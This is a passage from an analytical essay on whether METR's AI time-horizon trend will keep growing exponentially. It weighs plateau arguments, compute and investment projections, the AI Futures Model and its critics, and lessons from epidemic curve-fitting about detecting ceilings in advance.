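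This weaker claim is close to what Ge and colleagues say they want to establish. They call continued exponential growth plausible, describe their own account as a competing hypothesis, and write that they are not offering a rigorous forecast. The title of the ICML version makes a stronger claim, "Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially". In its abstract, they repeat that the inflection point has passed, say again that they are not offering a rigorous forecast, and call for better ways of evaluating AI forecasts. They do not reply there to the objection about minutes and logarithms. The evidence justifies asking the question in the preprint's title much more than it justifies the denial in the ICML title.

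### Diminishing returns and one-off gains

Most people who think AI progress is bending have not fitted a curve to any data. The blog post *Large language models are not improving exponentially* is a typical informal argument for this view. It objects to an essay by Mollick that presents AI progress as exponential, and argues that the essay's evidence points to logistic growth, and so to slower improvement in future. But a logistic curve also speeds up in absolute terms until its inflection point. Anyone who predicts slower improvement from here on has to show that progress has reached that point, which they can't do with capped test scores.

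A more substantial argument is based on diminishing returns. On many tests, scores rise by roughly equal steps each time developers multiply their resources by the same factor. If each ten-point gain requires ten times as much computing power as the last, the third requires a hundred times as much as the first. Developers can't keep multiplying their spending, so progress must slow.

The time horizon shows a similar but milder pattern. Kwa and colleagues estimate that the computing power used to train the most impressive language models grew at least 10,000-fold after GPT-2. Over about the same period, the horizon rose 3,300-fold, from two seconds to o3's 110 minutes. The horizon therefore grew by a somewhat smaller factor than computing power, even though algorithms also improved.

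But the horizon grew exponentially despite diminishing returns, because resources grew exponentially too. Diminishing returns are therefore a reason to expect a bend only if resource growth slows or returns diminish faster than they have so far. Kwa and colleagues doubt that computing power can grow by many more factors of ten within five years. They expect this limit to slow the trend somewhat, with more investment in algorithms making up part of the loss.

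Another informal argument is that recent gains came from one-time changes in method, such as teaching models to reason before answering or to use tools over many steps.

METR's study of failed attempts suggests how such a gain works. Kwa and colleagues found that in 12 of 31 failures by a version of GPT-4, the model had kept repeating an action that didn't work. Only two of 32 failures by o1 were of this kind. Developers can make most of that improvement only once. But half of the o1 failures came from giving up or submitting an answer too early, so fixing one weakness had exposed another for developers to work on.

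Even if a gain truly were one-off, progress would only slow afterward unless the other drivers of progress had also run out. The claim that base models have flattened is therefore important to Ge and colleagues' account, but their data provide little evidence about it.

### If the premises hold

Suppose Ge and colleagues are right that the base-model and reasoning terms multiply, that each follows a logistic curve with the dates they give, and that nothing of comparable size comes after reasoning. The reasoning term would then be at half its ceiling at its inflection point in June 2026, so it could at most double the horizon after that. Base models, long past their own inflection point, would add little.

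Until then, the two-part model roughly follows METR's exponential, so the time horizon doubles about once between late 2025 and July 2026. Reasoning adds a final doubling, for a total of two or slightly more. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, the horizon needs about five doublings to reach one working month. On these premises it never reaches a month, and forecasts of month-long tasks by 2028 are wrong altogether rather than a few years early.

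Ge and colleagues also allow for a milder outcome, in which growth is "possibly linear". For anyone forecasting month-long tasks, linear growth is nearly as bad as a plateau. From o1 in December 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, the horizon rose by about 98 minutes, a rate of some two and a half hours per year. At that pace, it would take almost 70 years to reach 167 hours, or one month of work.

The plateau forecast depends mostly on the premise that nothing replaces reasoning as a driver of progress. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they built this premise into their model, which predicts a plateau "unless significant breakthroughs happen". They read METR's exponential as an implicit bet that such breakthroughs will continue, and concede that these have been common over the past decade. They think it takes knowledge of the field to judge whether to expect another breakthrough as large as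 reasoning, and they leave that question to others.

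## The case for forecasting the causes of progress instead of the curve

Forecasters in the third camp prefer to start with the causes of progress. They think we can justify extending a trend for as long as we can project its causes. If we can foresee five more years of growth in chips, money and data, we can justify extending the curve by five years, at a slope that depends on how fast those inputs grow.

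### From computing power to the time horizon

The argument needs one regularity, which is that multiplying computing power by some factor always multiplies the time horizon by a fixed factor too. With C for computing power and h for the horizon, that means:

log h = α + γ × log C

Here γ measures how much the horizon gains from extra computing power. If computing power grows by a factor G every year, log C rises by log G a year and log h rises by γ × log G. This produces the straight line on METR's chart, with a doubling time of:

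T = log 2 / (γ × log G)

The date has dropped out of the explanation, and the trend bends when people stop buying exponentially more computing power.

Suppose the horizon doubles every 4 months, computing power grows 4x a year, and nothing else drives progress. Doubling every 4 months means growing eightfold a year, so γ is log 8 / log 4, or 1.5. If the growth of computing power then falls to 1.4x a year, the doubling time rises by a factor of log 4 / log 1.4, or about 4.1, to about 16 months. This is a severe slowdown but not a plateau, since the horizon still grows by two-thirds every year. The five doublings that separate Claude Opus 4.5 from a one-month horizon would take almost seven years instead of 20 months.

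If a developer's budget stopped growing, it could still buy about 1.4 times as much computing power each year as the year before. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research institute Epoch AI last updated in November 2026, puts the improvement in AI chips' performance per dollar at 1.49x a year since 2023. The longer-run figure is nearer 1.3x.

### How long can computing power keep growing?

The computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020 (Epoch AI's 90% interval is 4x to 6x). Training costs have risen 3.5x a year, so on a logarithmic scale, more than three-quarters of the growth came from higher spending and most of the rest from better chips.

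Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, from 2024, is the best-known attempt to find out when growth in training compute must end. It started from growth of 4x a year and examined four possible obstacles: electric power, chip manufacturing, data, and a "latency wall", the limit on training speed set by unavoidable delays in the computation. It concluded that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations would probably be feasible by 2030. That is about 10,000 times the computing power used to train GPT-4, according to the estimate in the forum post *Slowdown After 2028*.

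Its 2025 successor, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, again argued that computing power, investment, data, hardware and energy would probably keep growing exponentially to 2030. It said the most likely causes of a departure from trend were a change in investor sentiment or regulation, a shortage of chips or energy, and a change in how AI is produced, such as automated research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise calls exponential growth in the main inputs "technically feasible" until around 2030 and reports disagreement about energy and data, especially after 2030.

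These studies found no physical obstacle before 2030, but someone still has to pay. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) gave a less encouraging account of the funding. OpenAI's computing power grew about 4x a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI computing power only tripled in 2025. The leading developers were taking a growing share of the total. If two companies start with 20% of the total and keep growing at 4x a year while the world's stock grows at 3x, they will have 40% in about two and a half years and 80% within five. After that they can grow only as fast as the industry does.

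The industry would have trouble going faster. Spending on AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI calculates that sustaining 4x growth without a rising share would require that spending to more than double every year, even with better chips. If spending only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, around 8% of current world output. The world could afford that only if economic growth accelerated enormously.

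Companies can postpone this problem by borrowing. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind an expansion that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. About $34.5 billion pays for chips and $15.2 billion for data centers. The chipmaker Broadcom promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders charged 5.75% on the largest part of that $30 billion and 8.5% on the other $4.5 billion, which has no such promise and would be repaid last.

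Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit, which seems right for the next year or two. The shortage in 2026 was of computing capacity. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) described Anthropic's paying customers running into usage limits and outages because the company had too few servers. But lenders who risk $50 billion on a company whose revenue is multiplying have not agreed to risk trillions, and Broadcom and Google, which backed the loans, profit from the chips and data centers the loans pay for. If revenue stopped growing, financing could quickly become scarce.

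Spending on computing power was still growing as of November 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page put Anthropic's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter and growing 4x a year, while OpenAI's was growing 3x a year.

Power and construction limit growth mainly because they take time. OpenAI's data centers had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025, and the company expected a "low double-digit" number in 2027. Reaching 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027 would mean growth of 2.5x a year, down from 3x. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argued in 2025 that bigger projects take longer to build, so the wait between steps up in scale grows. Its example was Meta's Hyperion site, due in late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after the start. The November 2026 dashboard gives a build time of about two years for gigawatt-scale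 data centers and projects that Hyperion will have more than twice the capacity of today's largest site by January 2028. Hyperion's lead time, at least, now looks shorter than the four to five years given in 2025.

Growth in AI chip sales already shows signs of slowing. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but the change isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of Nvidia chips. Epoch AI estimates that the total stock of computing power has grown faster, at 3.3x a year since 2022, but if sales keep growing 2.5x a year, the stock's growth will eventually slow to that rate too.

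Training runs have also been getting longer, by about 1.4x a year. Epoch AI expects this to stop at around nine months, probably near 2027, because a longer run is a poor investment when better chips and methods arrive before it finishes. Growth in training compute would then slow from 5x to about 3.6x a year, unless developers make up the difference with more chips.

Data is the hardest of these inputs to project. According to the forum comment *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, the supply of text is plausibly something of a problem for models trained with 2026 computing power, and probably a big problem for those of 2028 to 2030. Nobody knows how well AI-written text, or practice on tasks with checkable answers, can make up for a shortage. In a data shortage, unlike a money shortage, computing power could keep growing while γ, the gain from each increase, got smaller.

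### Time horizons under a compute slowdown

To turn a slowdown in computing power into dates, a forecaster has to decide what happens to algorithms. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that they slow down too. Their model has two equations:

h = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, which multiplies the computing power C used for training, and E is the computing power used for experiments. The second equation describes research. A positive λ means more experiments bring faster progress, and a positive β means each further percentage improvement is harder to find than the last.

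Divide the second equation by A, and the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to E^λ / A^β. It can hold steady only if the top and bottom grow equally fast, which happens when algorithms grow at λ/β times the rate of experiments. If training and experiments always take the same shares of total computing power, then:

growth rate of h = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of computing power

When growth in computing power slows, both terms in the bracket shrink, because developers train smaller models than they otherwise would and run fewer experiments. If computing power grows half as fast, the horizon also grows half as fast.

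Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ is constant from the steady growth rates of the horizon and computing power between 2019 and 2025. They also checked this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share algorithms but differ in size. With a single slope for all 30 data points, computing power explained about 91% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon within each group of points. The line flattened somewhat at the top, though. One likely reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the biggest model had too little data for its size. Correcting for this raised the figure to about 95%. A shortage of data might cause similar flattening across the whole field.

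The forecast uses OpenAI's plans for spending on computing power, as *The Information* reported them in September 2025. Under those plans, growth stays near its old rate until about 2028 and then slows. The forecast extends the 2029–30 rate from there. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability it arrives seven years later than under a simple extrapolation. The 80% milestone is delayed more because more of its doublings fall in the slow period.

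The delays grow if γ declines. When Whitfill and colleagues let the returns to computing power fall at the rate their two model families suggest, the delay to a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven. They don't consider the evidence for either version decisive.

The assumption about algorithms matters at least as much. They estimate that algorithms have been improving about 3.5x a year, with a 95% interval of 2x to 37x. The table compares two cases, both starting from 4x growth and a 4-month doubling time. In the first, algorithms keep improving at 3.5x a year even if growth in computing power slows. In the second, everything depends on computing power.

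| Growth of computing power | Doubling time if algorithms slow too | Five doublings take | Doubling time if algorithms keep improving 3.5x a year | Five doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x a year | 4 months | 1.7 years | 4 months | 1.7 years |
| 2.5x a year | 6 months | 2.5 years | 5 months | 2.0 years |
| 1.4x a year | 16 months | 6.9 years | 7 months | 2.8 years |
| None | never doubles | never | 8 months | 3.5 years |

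The same slowdown in chips can thus disrupt a forecast of month-long tasks slightly or severely. The real effect is probably somewhere between the columns, because experiments need computing power but researchers can test some ideas with little of it. Whitfill and colleagues tried adding human researchers to the model, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6x a year, and found that halving the growth of computing power would then cut the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. They leave out AI systems that speed up research without more chips, and say that their forecast holds only until such systems arrive.

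Recent data are also hard to reconcile with their model. If the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of computing power, the horizon's growth should accelerate only if computing power's growth does. Yet METR's estimate of the doubling time is 196 days for the whole period and 89 days since 2024, while Epoch AI's figures show no comparable jump in the growth of training compute.

### A temporary boost from reinforcement learning

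In early 2026, a popular explanation for faster progress was that reinforcement learning's share of computing power was growing rapidly but temporarily. If reinforcement learning starts at 2% of a training budget that grows 4x a year, and developers increase its computing power 12x a year, its share triples annually, from 2% to 6%, 18% and 54%. The share cannot triple again, so from then on reinforcement learning can grow little faster than the whole budget, and the extra speed disappears.

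Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, makes this argument in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The rival explanation is that the horizon had begun to rise faster than exponentially, as one would expect as it heads towards infinity. Kokotajlo leans against this explanation because progress also sped up on other tests, for which theory predicts no such rise. A common cause, such as reinforcement learning, better explains the wider speedup.

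If the argument is right, progress would slow to its old pace but keep the gains from the faster period. After two years of doubling every 89 days instead of every 196, the horizon would be about 22 times as long as it would otherwise have been, which puts it about 2.4 years ahead of the old trend. Extending the fast trend would therefore overestimate later growth, while returning to the old trend line would underestimate the horizon by ignoring the recent models.

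The timing is much less certain. In December 2025 Kokotajlo expected the pace to start reverting "about now", or whenever reinforcement learning became most of training. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) found that the newest models were still on the fast trend. The argument could still be right, because we can't get a date from it without knowing reinforcement learning's share of training, and better practice tasks could keep the gains coming for a while after that share stops rising. But the finding shows how hard it is to predict when a trend will change, even with a plausible mechanism.

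### The AI Futures Model

The most elaborate forecast from causes is the AI Futures Model, which combines METR's trend with projections of what drives that trend. It was built by the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own development. The model's first milestone is an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading developer would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

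The calculation starts from projections of a developer's computing power and staff, which AI Futures Project confirms grow more slowly in later years. The model converts these into improvements in software, allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Software efficiency multiplied by training compute gives "effective compute", which the model relates to the time horizon using METR's data. The forecasters treat the Automated Coder as having arrived when the time horizon reaches a chosen length. Along the way, AI increasingly helps with the research. Two later stages cover AI's judgment about which experiments to run, and what happens once AI needs no human researchers. The forecasters run the model many times with different values for the uncertain quantities.

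Forecasting the causes of progress makes the reasons for a bend in the curve explicit. Slower growth in chips slows progress, while AI's help with research speeds it up. Time horizons may also become easier to double as they get longer, because the skills for managing a ten-year project probably carry over to a twenty-year one.

The forecast depends heavily on whether growth is assumed to be faster than exponential. With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, switching to exponential growth delayed the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. Exponential growth with the recent 4-month doubling time gave 2030. The required time horizon is also uncertain. AI Futures Project quotes Kokotajlo asking whether one month at 80% reliability would be enough, or whether it would take 100 years. In early 2026, Kokotajlo lowered the assumed requirement from three years to one and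 the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Largely as a result, Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Co-author Eli Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

By mid-2026 AI Futures Project considered the time horizon a weak basis for forecasting an Automated Coder, since it was unclear whether any finite horizon would correspond to one. It added two alternatives, the revenue of AI companies and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. A simplified version of the uplift method tracks the gain over working without AI. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2x, a gain of 1. An Automated Coder would correspond to 20x, a gain of 19. Getting from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months at 5 months each.

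All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is only a modest reason for confidence, because the same people chose the settings for every method and acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favored values that confirmed their views. The current uplift is also hard to measure. Kokotajlo's lower bound, based on a METR study, was 1.04x, and starting there would more than double the wait, to nearly four years.

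### Too many free choices

A forecaster who can adjust this many settings can reach almost any date. The blogger titotal, a physicist, made the best-known version of this complaint in June 2025 about the model behind *AI 2027*. *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* quotes titotal as wanting models to have "strong conceptual justifications or empirical validation with existing data" before people act on them. Titotal found neither in this model, arguing that many curves fit the past horizons and that this one fitted them poorly when run backwards. Titotal offered no rival forecast, arguing that precise dates would only make people overconfident, and advised plans that can cope with extreme uncertainty.

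The forecasters rejected most of this but conceded some errors, and paid titotal $500 for finding them. Fixing one bug in how the model handled AI's contribution to research would have moved its median date for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, by nine months. After all the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, the median moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. That first bug also explained much of the model's poor fit to the past. Fixing it made the faster-than-exponential version fit much better and the exponential version fit worse. The forecasters call the good fit luck, because they hadn't run the model backwards before publishing it.

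Corrections of 27 months are large, about as wide as METR's whole 80% interval for a one-month horizon. The replacement model then moved the typical date by up to five years from the original's, and AI Futures Project writes that improvements to the modelling had changed its views more than new evidence about AI had. About two of the five years came from expecting less help from AI before it can do all the coding, and one from expecting slower growth in computing power and staff. So titotal's complaint about validation stands, because a model whose answer depends this much on its structure can't yet justify precise dates.

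The forecasters' best reply is that people still have to make assumptions without a model. Someone deciding whether to start law school has to act on some view of when AI might do a lawyer's work, even if only by assuming that it is far away. METR's straight line has only two parameters because whoever extends it has already assumed that the inputs will keep growing as before and that AI's help with research won't change the pace of progress. A causal model at least makes such assumptions explicit, so critics can find them, as titotal did.

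### Extrapolating the inputs

A more basic objection is that forecasters who project computing power instead of the time horizon have usually just extended a different curve. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* multiplies two trends, 2.25x annual growth in the world's AI computing power and 1.5x annual growth in the leading company's share of it, to get 3.4x a year for the company. Whitfill and colleagues use a company's plans up to 2030 and then a constant growth rate. Epoch AI's calculation about the leading developers extends two growth rates until they can no longer both hold.

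These extrapolations have one advantage over the original, which is that we know something about where they must stop. A company's share of the world's AI computing power can't pass 100%. OpenAI had perhaps an eighth at the end of 2025, and would reach 100% in about five years if its share grew 1.5x a year. Spending can't exceed world output. We know of no similar limit on the length of the tasks an AI could complete.

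Forecasters can also see inputs early. If a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, most of the large sites that will be running in late 2028 are already under construction or under contract, and outsiders can count them. Projections past that date depend on what investors will decide after seeing models that don't exist yet. Those decisions will depend on how good the models are, which is what the forecast was supposed to predict.

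## Whether data can reveal a plateau in advance

If the time horizon is approaching a ceiling, existing measurements might already show it, and forecasters could predict the plateau without understanding its causes. For a logistic curve, we can calculate how large the early signs of slowing would be and compare them with the errors in METR's estimates.

### How large the early signs would be

A logistic curve with ceiling K and early growth rate r follows this equation:

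dy/dt = r × y × (1 − y/K)

Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, which is the slope of the curve on a logarithmic chart:

growth rate = r × (1 − y/K)

Growth therefore slows from the start, but at first by almost nothing. Now let E be the exponential that the curve followed when it was far below its ceiling, extended to the present. Solving the equation gives:

1/y = 1/E + 1/K

Multiplying through by y gives y/E = 1 − y/K, so the curve y falls short of the exponential E by the fraction y/K, the share of the ceiling K it has reached.

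| Share of ceiling reached, and shortfall from the exponential | Growth rate, relative to the early rate | Doubling time, if it was 131 days at first |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 132 days |
| 10% | 90% | 146 days |
| 25% | 75% | 175 days |
| 50% (inflection point) | 50% | 262 days |
| 75% | 25% | 524 days |

METR's measurement error is much larger than the early gap between a logistic curve and an exponential. METR estimated a time horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval of 170 to 729. The old exponential would lie above that interval only once the logistic curve had passed about 56% of its ceiling. One measurement of this quality therefore can't rule out continued exponential growth until after the inflection point, which is at half the ceiling.

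Measuring many models helps, but they all attempt the same tasks, so their measurements share many errors. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor is harmless here because it shifts the whole line without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

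Errors that mainly affect the longest tasks are more serious, because a bend in the trend would appear at that end of the chart. METR (2026) recalculated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 using only tasks that had never been public, and the estimate fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to just over seven. A logistic curve at 40% of its ceiling is also 40% below the exponential it followed early on. The human times for the longest tasks are also probably too high on average, since the largest values in any noisy set tend to be overestimates. Correcting for this might lower the newest horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

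### Ceilings of 100 hours and 10,000 hours

Suppose the horizon is now five hours, close to the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5. A 100-hour ceiling would put it 5%, or about 16 minutes, below the earlier exponential trend, while a 10,000-hour ceiling would put it nine seconds below. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 is more than nine hours wide, too wide to distinguish the two. The growth rate doesn't distinguish them either. If the doubling time was initially 131 days, it would now be 138 days under the 100-hour ceiling and still 131 under the 10,000-hour one, and METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days.

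Such a measurement should barely change anyone's mind about which ceiling is right. If we treat METR's interval as a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the 5% gap is about a seventh of the standard error. Even if we knew the early exponential exactly, a measurement that matched one ceiling's prediction would raise the odds of that ceiling over the other by only about 1%, which would move someone from 50% to about 50.2%.

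Yet the two ceilings lead to very different forecasts. After three more of the early doubling times, the horizon would be 30 hours under the lower ceiling and 40 under the higher one. After five, it would be 63 hours under the lower and 158 under the higher. Only the higher curve would ever reach 167 hours, a working month, and it would do so almost immediately afterwards.

The data are much better at ruling out a ceiling that is very near. If the ceiling were six hours, growth would have slowed to a sixth of its early rate by five hours, and the doubling time would have risen from 131 days to more than two years. A few new models would probably be enough to reveal that slowdown. Steady exponential growth is therefore evidence against a ceiling just above the present level, but it is nearly useless for telling whether the ceiling is 20 or 2,000 times that level.

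### Curves that give no warning

The logistic curve is a fairly easy case, because it starts to bend early. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, replace the bracket in the logistic equation with a general braking term, H(y), which starts at 1 and falls to zero at the ceiling. If we know that the curve is logistic, three perfect measurements are enough to calculate its ceiling. But consider this alternative:

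H(y) = the smaller of 1 and 2 − 2y/K

Until y reaches half the ceiling K, H is exactly 1 and growth is exponential. Even infinitely many perfect measurements from that period would contain no information about K.

The example is artificial, but limits of this kind are easy to imagine. A developer with more training text than it can use trains its models as if the supply were endless, so the curve might show no sign of a coming shortage until shortly before it matters. Sandberg and colleagues illustrate this with two simulated epidemics that had quite different settings. In each, a tenth of the population catches the disease quickly, and the rest have a different level of immunity and a longer incubation period. The case counts matched for 18 days and then diverged sharply.

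Fitting a logistic curve will produce an estimated ceiling even if the data don't reveal one, but much of the estimate's apparent certainty comes from assuming that the curve is logistic. Sandberg and colleagues report that early fits tend to put the inflection point close to the date of the forecast and the ceiling near twice the current level. They advise treating such ceilings as lower bounds unless there is reason to think growth starts to slow unusually early. The single logistic curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data has its inflection point about five months before the release of the newest model they used. This bias could explain that result, but so could a real inflection point in mid-2025.

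Early fits can also overestimate the final level. *COVID-19 epidemic outcome predictions based on logistic fitting* (Tátrai and Várallyay, 2020) fitted curves to early data from Chinese regions where the epidemic had already ended. The first fits often predicted 10 to 50 times the actual number of infections. The predictions became usable once the case count had passed about a third of the fitted ceiling.

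This rule depends on the fitted ceiling, which may be wrong. Brazil's data easily satisfied it by 27 March 2020. The fitted curve put the final total at 5,288 infections, almost two-thirds of which had already been recorded, and projected that the epidemic would be 95% complete by 6 April. Brazil went on to record tens of millions of infections. Tátrai and Várallyay had assumed that testing and social behavior would stay the same, and an AI forecaster who fits a ceiling has to make a similar assumption about research and investment.

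### Why Spain's peak was hard to predict

Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Predictability* that no one can precisely forecast the turning point of an epidemic while it is still growing.

They added lockdown to a standard model of an epidemic. Infected people pass on the disease at a rate β, and recover or die at a combined rate m. Healthy people enter confinement at a rate q and leave it at a rate p, either because they do essential work or because they break the rules. Once the lockdown has taken full effect, the number of infected people grows at this rate:

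long-run growth rate = β × p/(p + q) − m

If the result is negative, infections peak and then decline. If it is positive, they keep growing exponentially, but more slowly, until too few people are left to infect. The curve bends downward in both cases, so a bend doesn't show that the lockdown will stop the epidemic.

Castro and colleagues fitted the model to Spain's daily figures from 1 to 29 March 2020. The curve matched the past well, but the forecasts included both a flattening and continued exponential growth. Confinement produced a peak in only 26% of the scenarios consistent with the data. The real peak came around 18 April. Spain closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, the day after the data ended, and this may have changed the outcome, so the peak doesn't show that the forecast was bad.

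Castro and colleagues repeated the exercise with data they had generated from the model itself. These figures were complete and free of error, and the model was correct by construction. Using only the growth phase, they still got a wide range of possible futures, so poor data alone doesn't explain the uncertainty.

The values they used show why. They set β at 0.425 per day, p at 0.007, q at 0.062 and m at 0.021. The long-run growth rate is then the small difference 0.043 − 0.021, or about 2.2% a day. The early data depend only weakly on p, but if p were 0.003 instead of 0.007, the growth rate would be slightly negative and the epidemic would peak. Any practical fitting method allows for random error, so a range of values for p will fit, and exponential growth magnifies the differences between them. Adding more days of data did not always narrow the range.

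This example also shows how much growth can slow without stopping. Before the lockdown, infections in the simulated epidemic double in less than two days. In the long run they double about once a month, which is much slower but still exponential.

Other epidemics suggest that detecting a slowdown is easier than predicting a turning point. In Britain's 2001 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, cases peaked on day 43. *Forecasting the 2001 Foot-and-Mouth Disease Epidemic in the UK* reports that ten days of data were not enough to distinguish exponential growth from slower growth, but 20 to 30 days were. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* reports that the turning points in Toronto's 2003 SARS outbreak became detectable five to ten days after they happened.

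### How far the comparison with epidemics goes

Like an epidemic, AI progress compounds, so a small difference in the growth rate becomes a large difference in the forecast. It also has several drivers, which can weaken by different amounts. If growth in computing power slows, the time horizon might keep growing exponentially at a slower rate or begin to level off, and the first few models after the change would look much the same either way.

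AI progress is in some respects harder to forecast than the spread of a disease. Forecasters have a theory and a known maximum for a disease, but they have neither for AI. Epidemiologists also get new figures every day, while METR's January 2026 update re-estimated the horizons of only 14 models.

But Spain was hard to forecast partly because it was close to the boundary between growth and decline. Castro and colleagues found the widest range of forecasts in the regions nearest to that boundary. We have no particular reason to think that AI progress is close to an equivalent boundary, so their result can't show that a plateau in AI would be just as hard to predict. Their work is better evidence for the narrower claim that a good fit to past growth doesn't make a model reliable about when growth will end.

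Information from outside the curve can help a great deal in predicting a plateau. For the Zika outbreak in Brazil, *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* found that estimates of the final size stabilized only once the data ran slightly past the turning point. But the disease depends on mosquitoes, which become scarce from May, so the turning point probably had to come before then. Assuming a date close to the real one brought the estimated size close to its final value. A count of the data centers under construction might similarly help forecasters predict a plateau in AI. This is a good argument for the third camp, since forecasters can learn about a ceiling from its causes long before it shows in the trend.

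### What comparing curves can show

METR gives two reasons for not fitting a logistic curve to its time horizons. The much stronger one is that when all the data come from the left side of the curve, small changes in them lead to "wildly different asymptotes", meaning ceilings. The other is that a logistic curve fits poorly because growth has shown no sign of slowing. This isn't quite right, since a logistic curve with a distant enough ceiling is almost identical to an exponential and fits the data just as well.

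A straight line fits METR's data poorly, which shows that the horizon has not been growing by a fixed number of minutes per year. A hyperbola also fits poorly, which counts against one simple form of accelerating growth. Neither result helps determine whether there is a ceiling, because the line, the hyperbola and the exponential all grow without limit.

Kwa and colleagues also considered a more flexible curve, whose growth rate changes exponentially. This curve becomes an ordinary exponential when one parameter is close to zero, as a logistic curve does when its ceiling is very high. Both can therefore always fit the data at least as well as an exponential, so a closer fit would prove little unless the curve also better predicted the performance of models released after it was fitted.

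A straight line can fit the logarithms of a logistic curve even better than METR's 96%. Defenders of the exponential often cite its close fit, but a fit of 96% is no evidence against a distant ceiling and can't by itself show that the inflection point is still ahead. If we fit a straight line to the logarithms of a perfect logistic curve at eight evenly spaced dates, from about a thousandth of its ceiling to its inflection point, the line accounts for 99.6% of the variation. Yet the curve's proportional growth rate has halved by the last date. The last point is 50% below the curve's early exponential trend but only 23% below the fitted line, because the slowdown also makes the fitted line less steep.

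### Watching the doubling time

A better test is to estimate the doubling time separately for recent models and check whether it is longer than for earlier ones. A single line fitted to the whole period hides most of the change. In the example above, that line's doubling time is only 9% longer than the early doubling time.

METR's fits to recent models show the doubling time getting shorter. This trend is better evidence against a recent inflection point than how closely the overall curve fits the data, but it does not rule out a distant ceiling or a limit that has no effect until progress reaches it.

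Estimates over short periods are noisy, though. METR's estimates rose from 101 minutes for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November, which implies a doubling time of about 112 days. If the errors in the two estimates were independent, the 95% interval for the doubling time would run from about two months to 17 months. The real uncertainty is smaller because the estimates share many of their errors, but two releases are clearly too few to establish a bend in the trend. A change in the tasks could also look like a bend. Nguyen and Fithian warn that, beyond the range METR has measured, the difficulty of tasks for an AI may rise faster or slower with the time they take humans than it has so far.

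If the doubling time gets longer, we can distinguish a plateau from a slowdown by plotting the growth rate against the horizon. For a logistic curve, the plot is a straight line that falls to zero at the ceiling. Suppose the doubling time is 138 days when the horizon is five hours and 175 days when it is 25 hours. A line through those two points implies a ceiling of about 100 hours and a doubling time of 262 days at 50 hours. If the doubling time is still 175 days at 50 hours, growth has settled at a slower rate and the estimate of a 100-hour ceiling was wrong. This test needs reliable measurements at 25 and 50 hours, but measurements with METR's January 2026 tasks become unreliable above 16 hours.

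## How extrapolation has performed in other fields

A trend's own data seldom show when it is about to end, but we can test how well extrapolation would have worked on the many trends in older fields whose outcomes we know. A forecaster picks a past date, extends the trend using only the data available by then, and compares the result with what happened. Forecasters call this hindcasting, a form of out-of-sample test, and repeating it thousands of times shows how large the errors usually are.

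### Hindcasting 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, ran such a test on the yearly costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing, polyester fiber and beer. They read Moore's law broadly, as the claim that a technology's cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each year, and write it as a random walk with drift:

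y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

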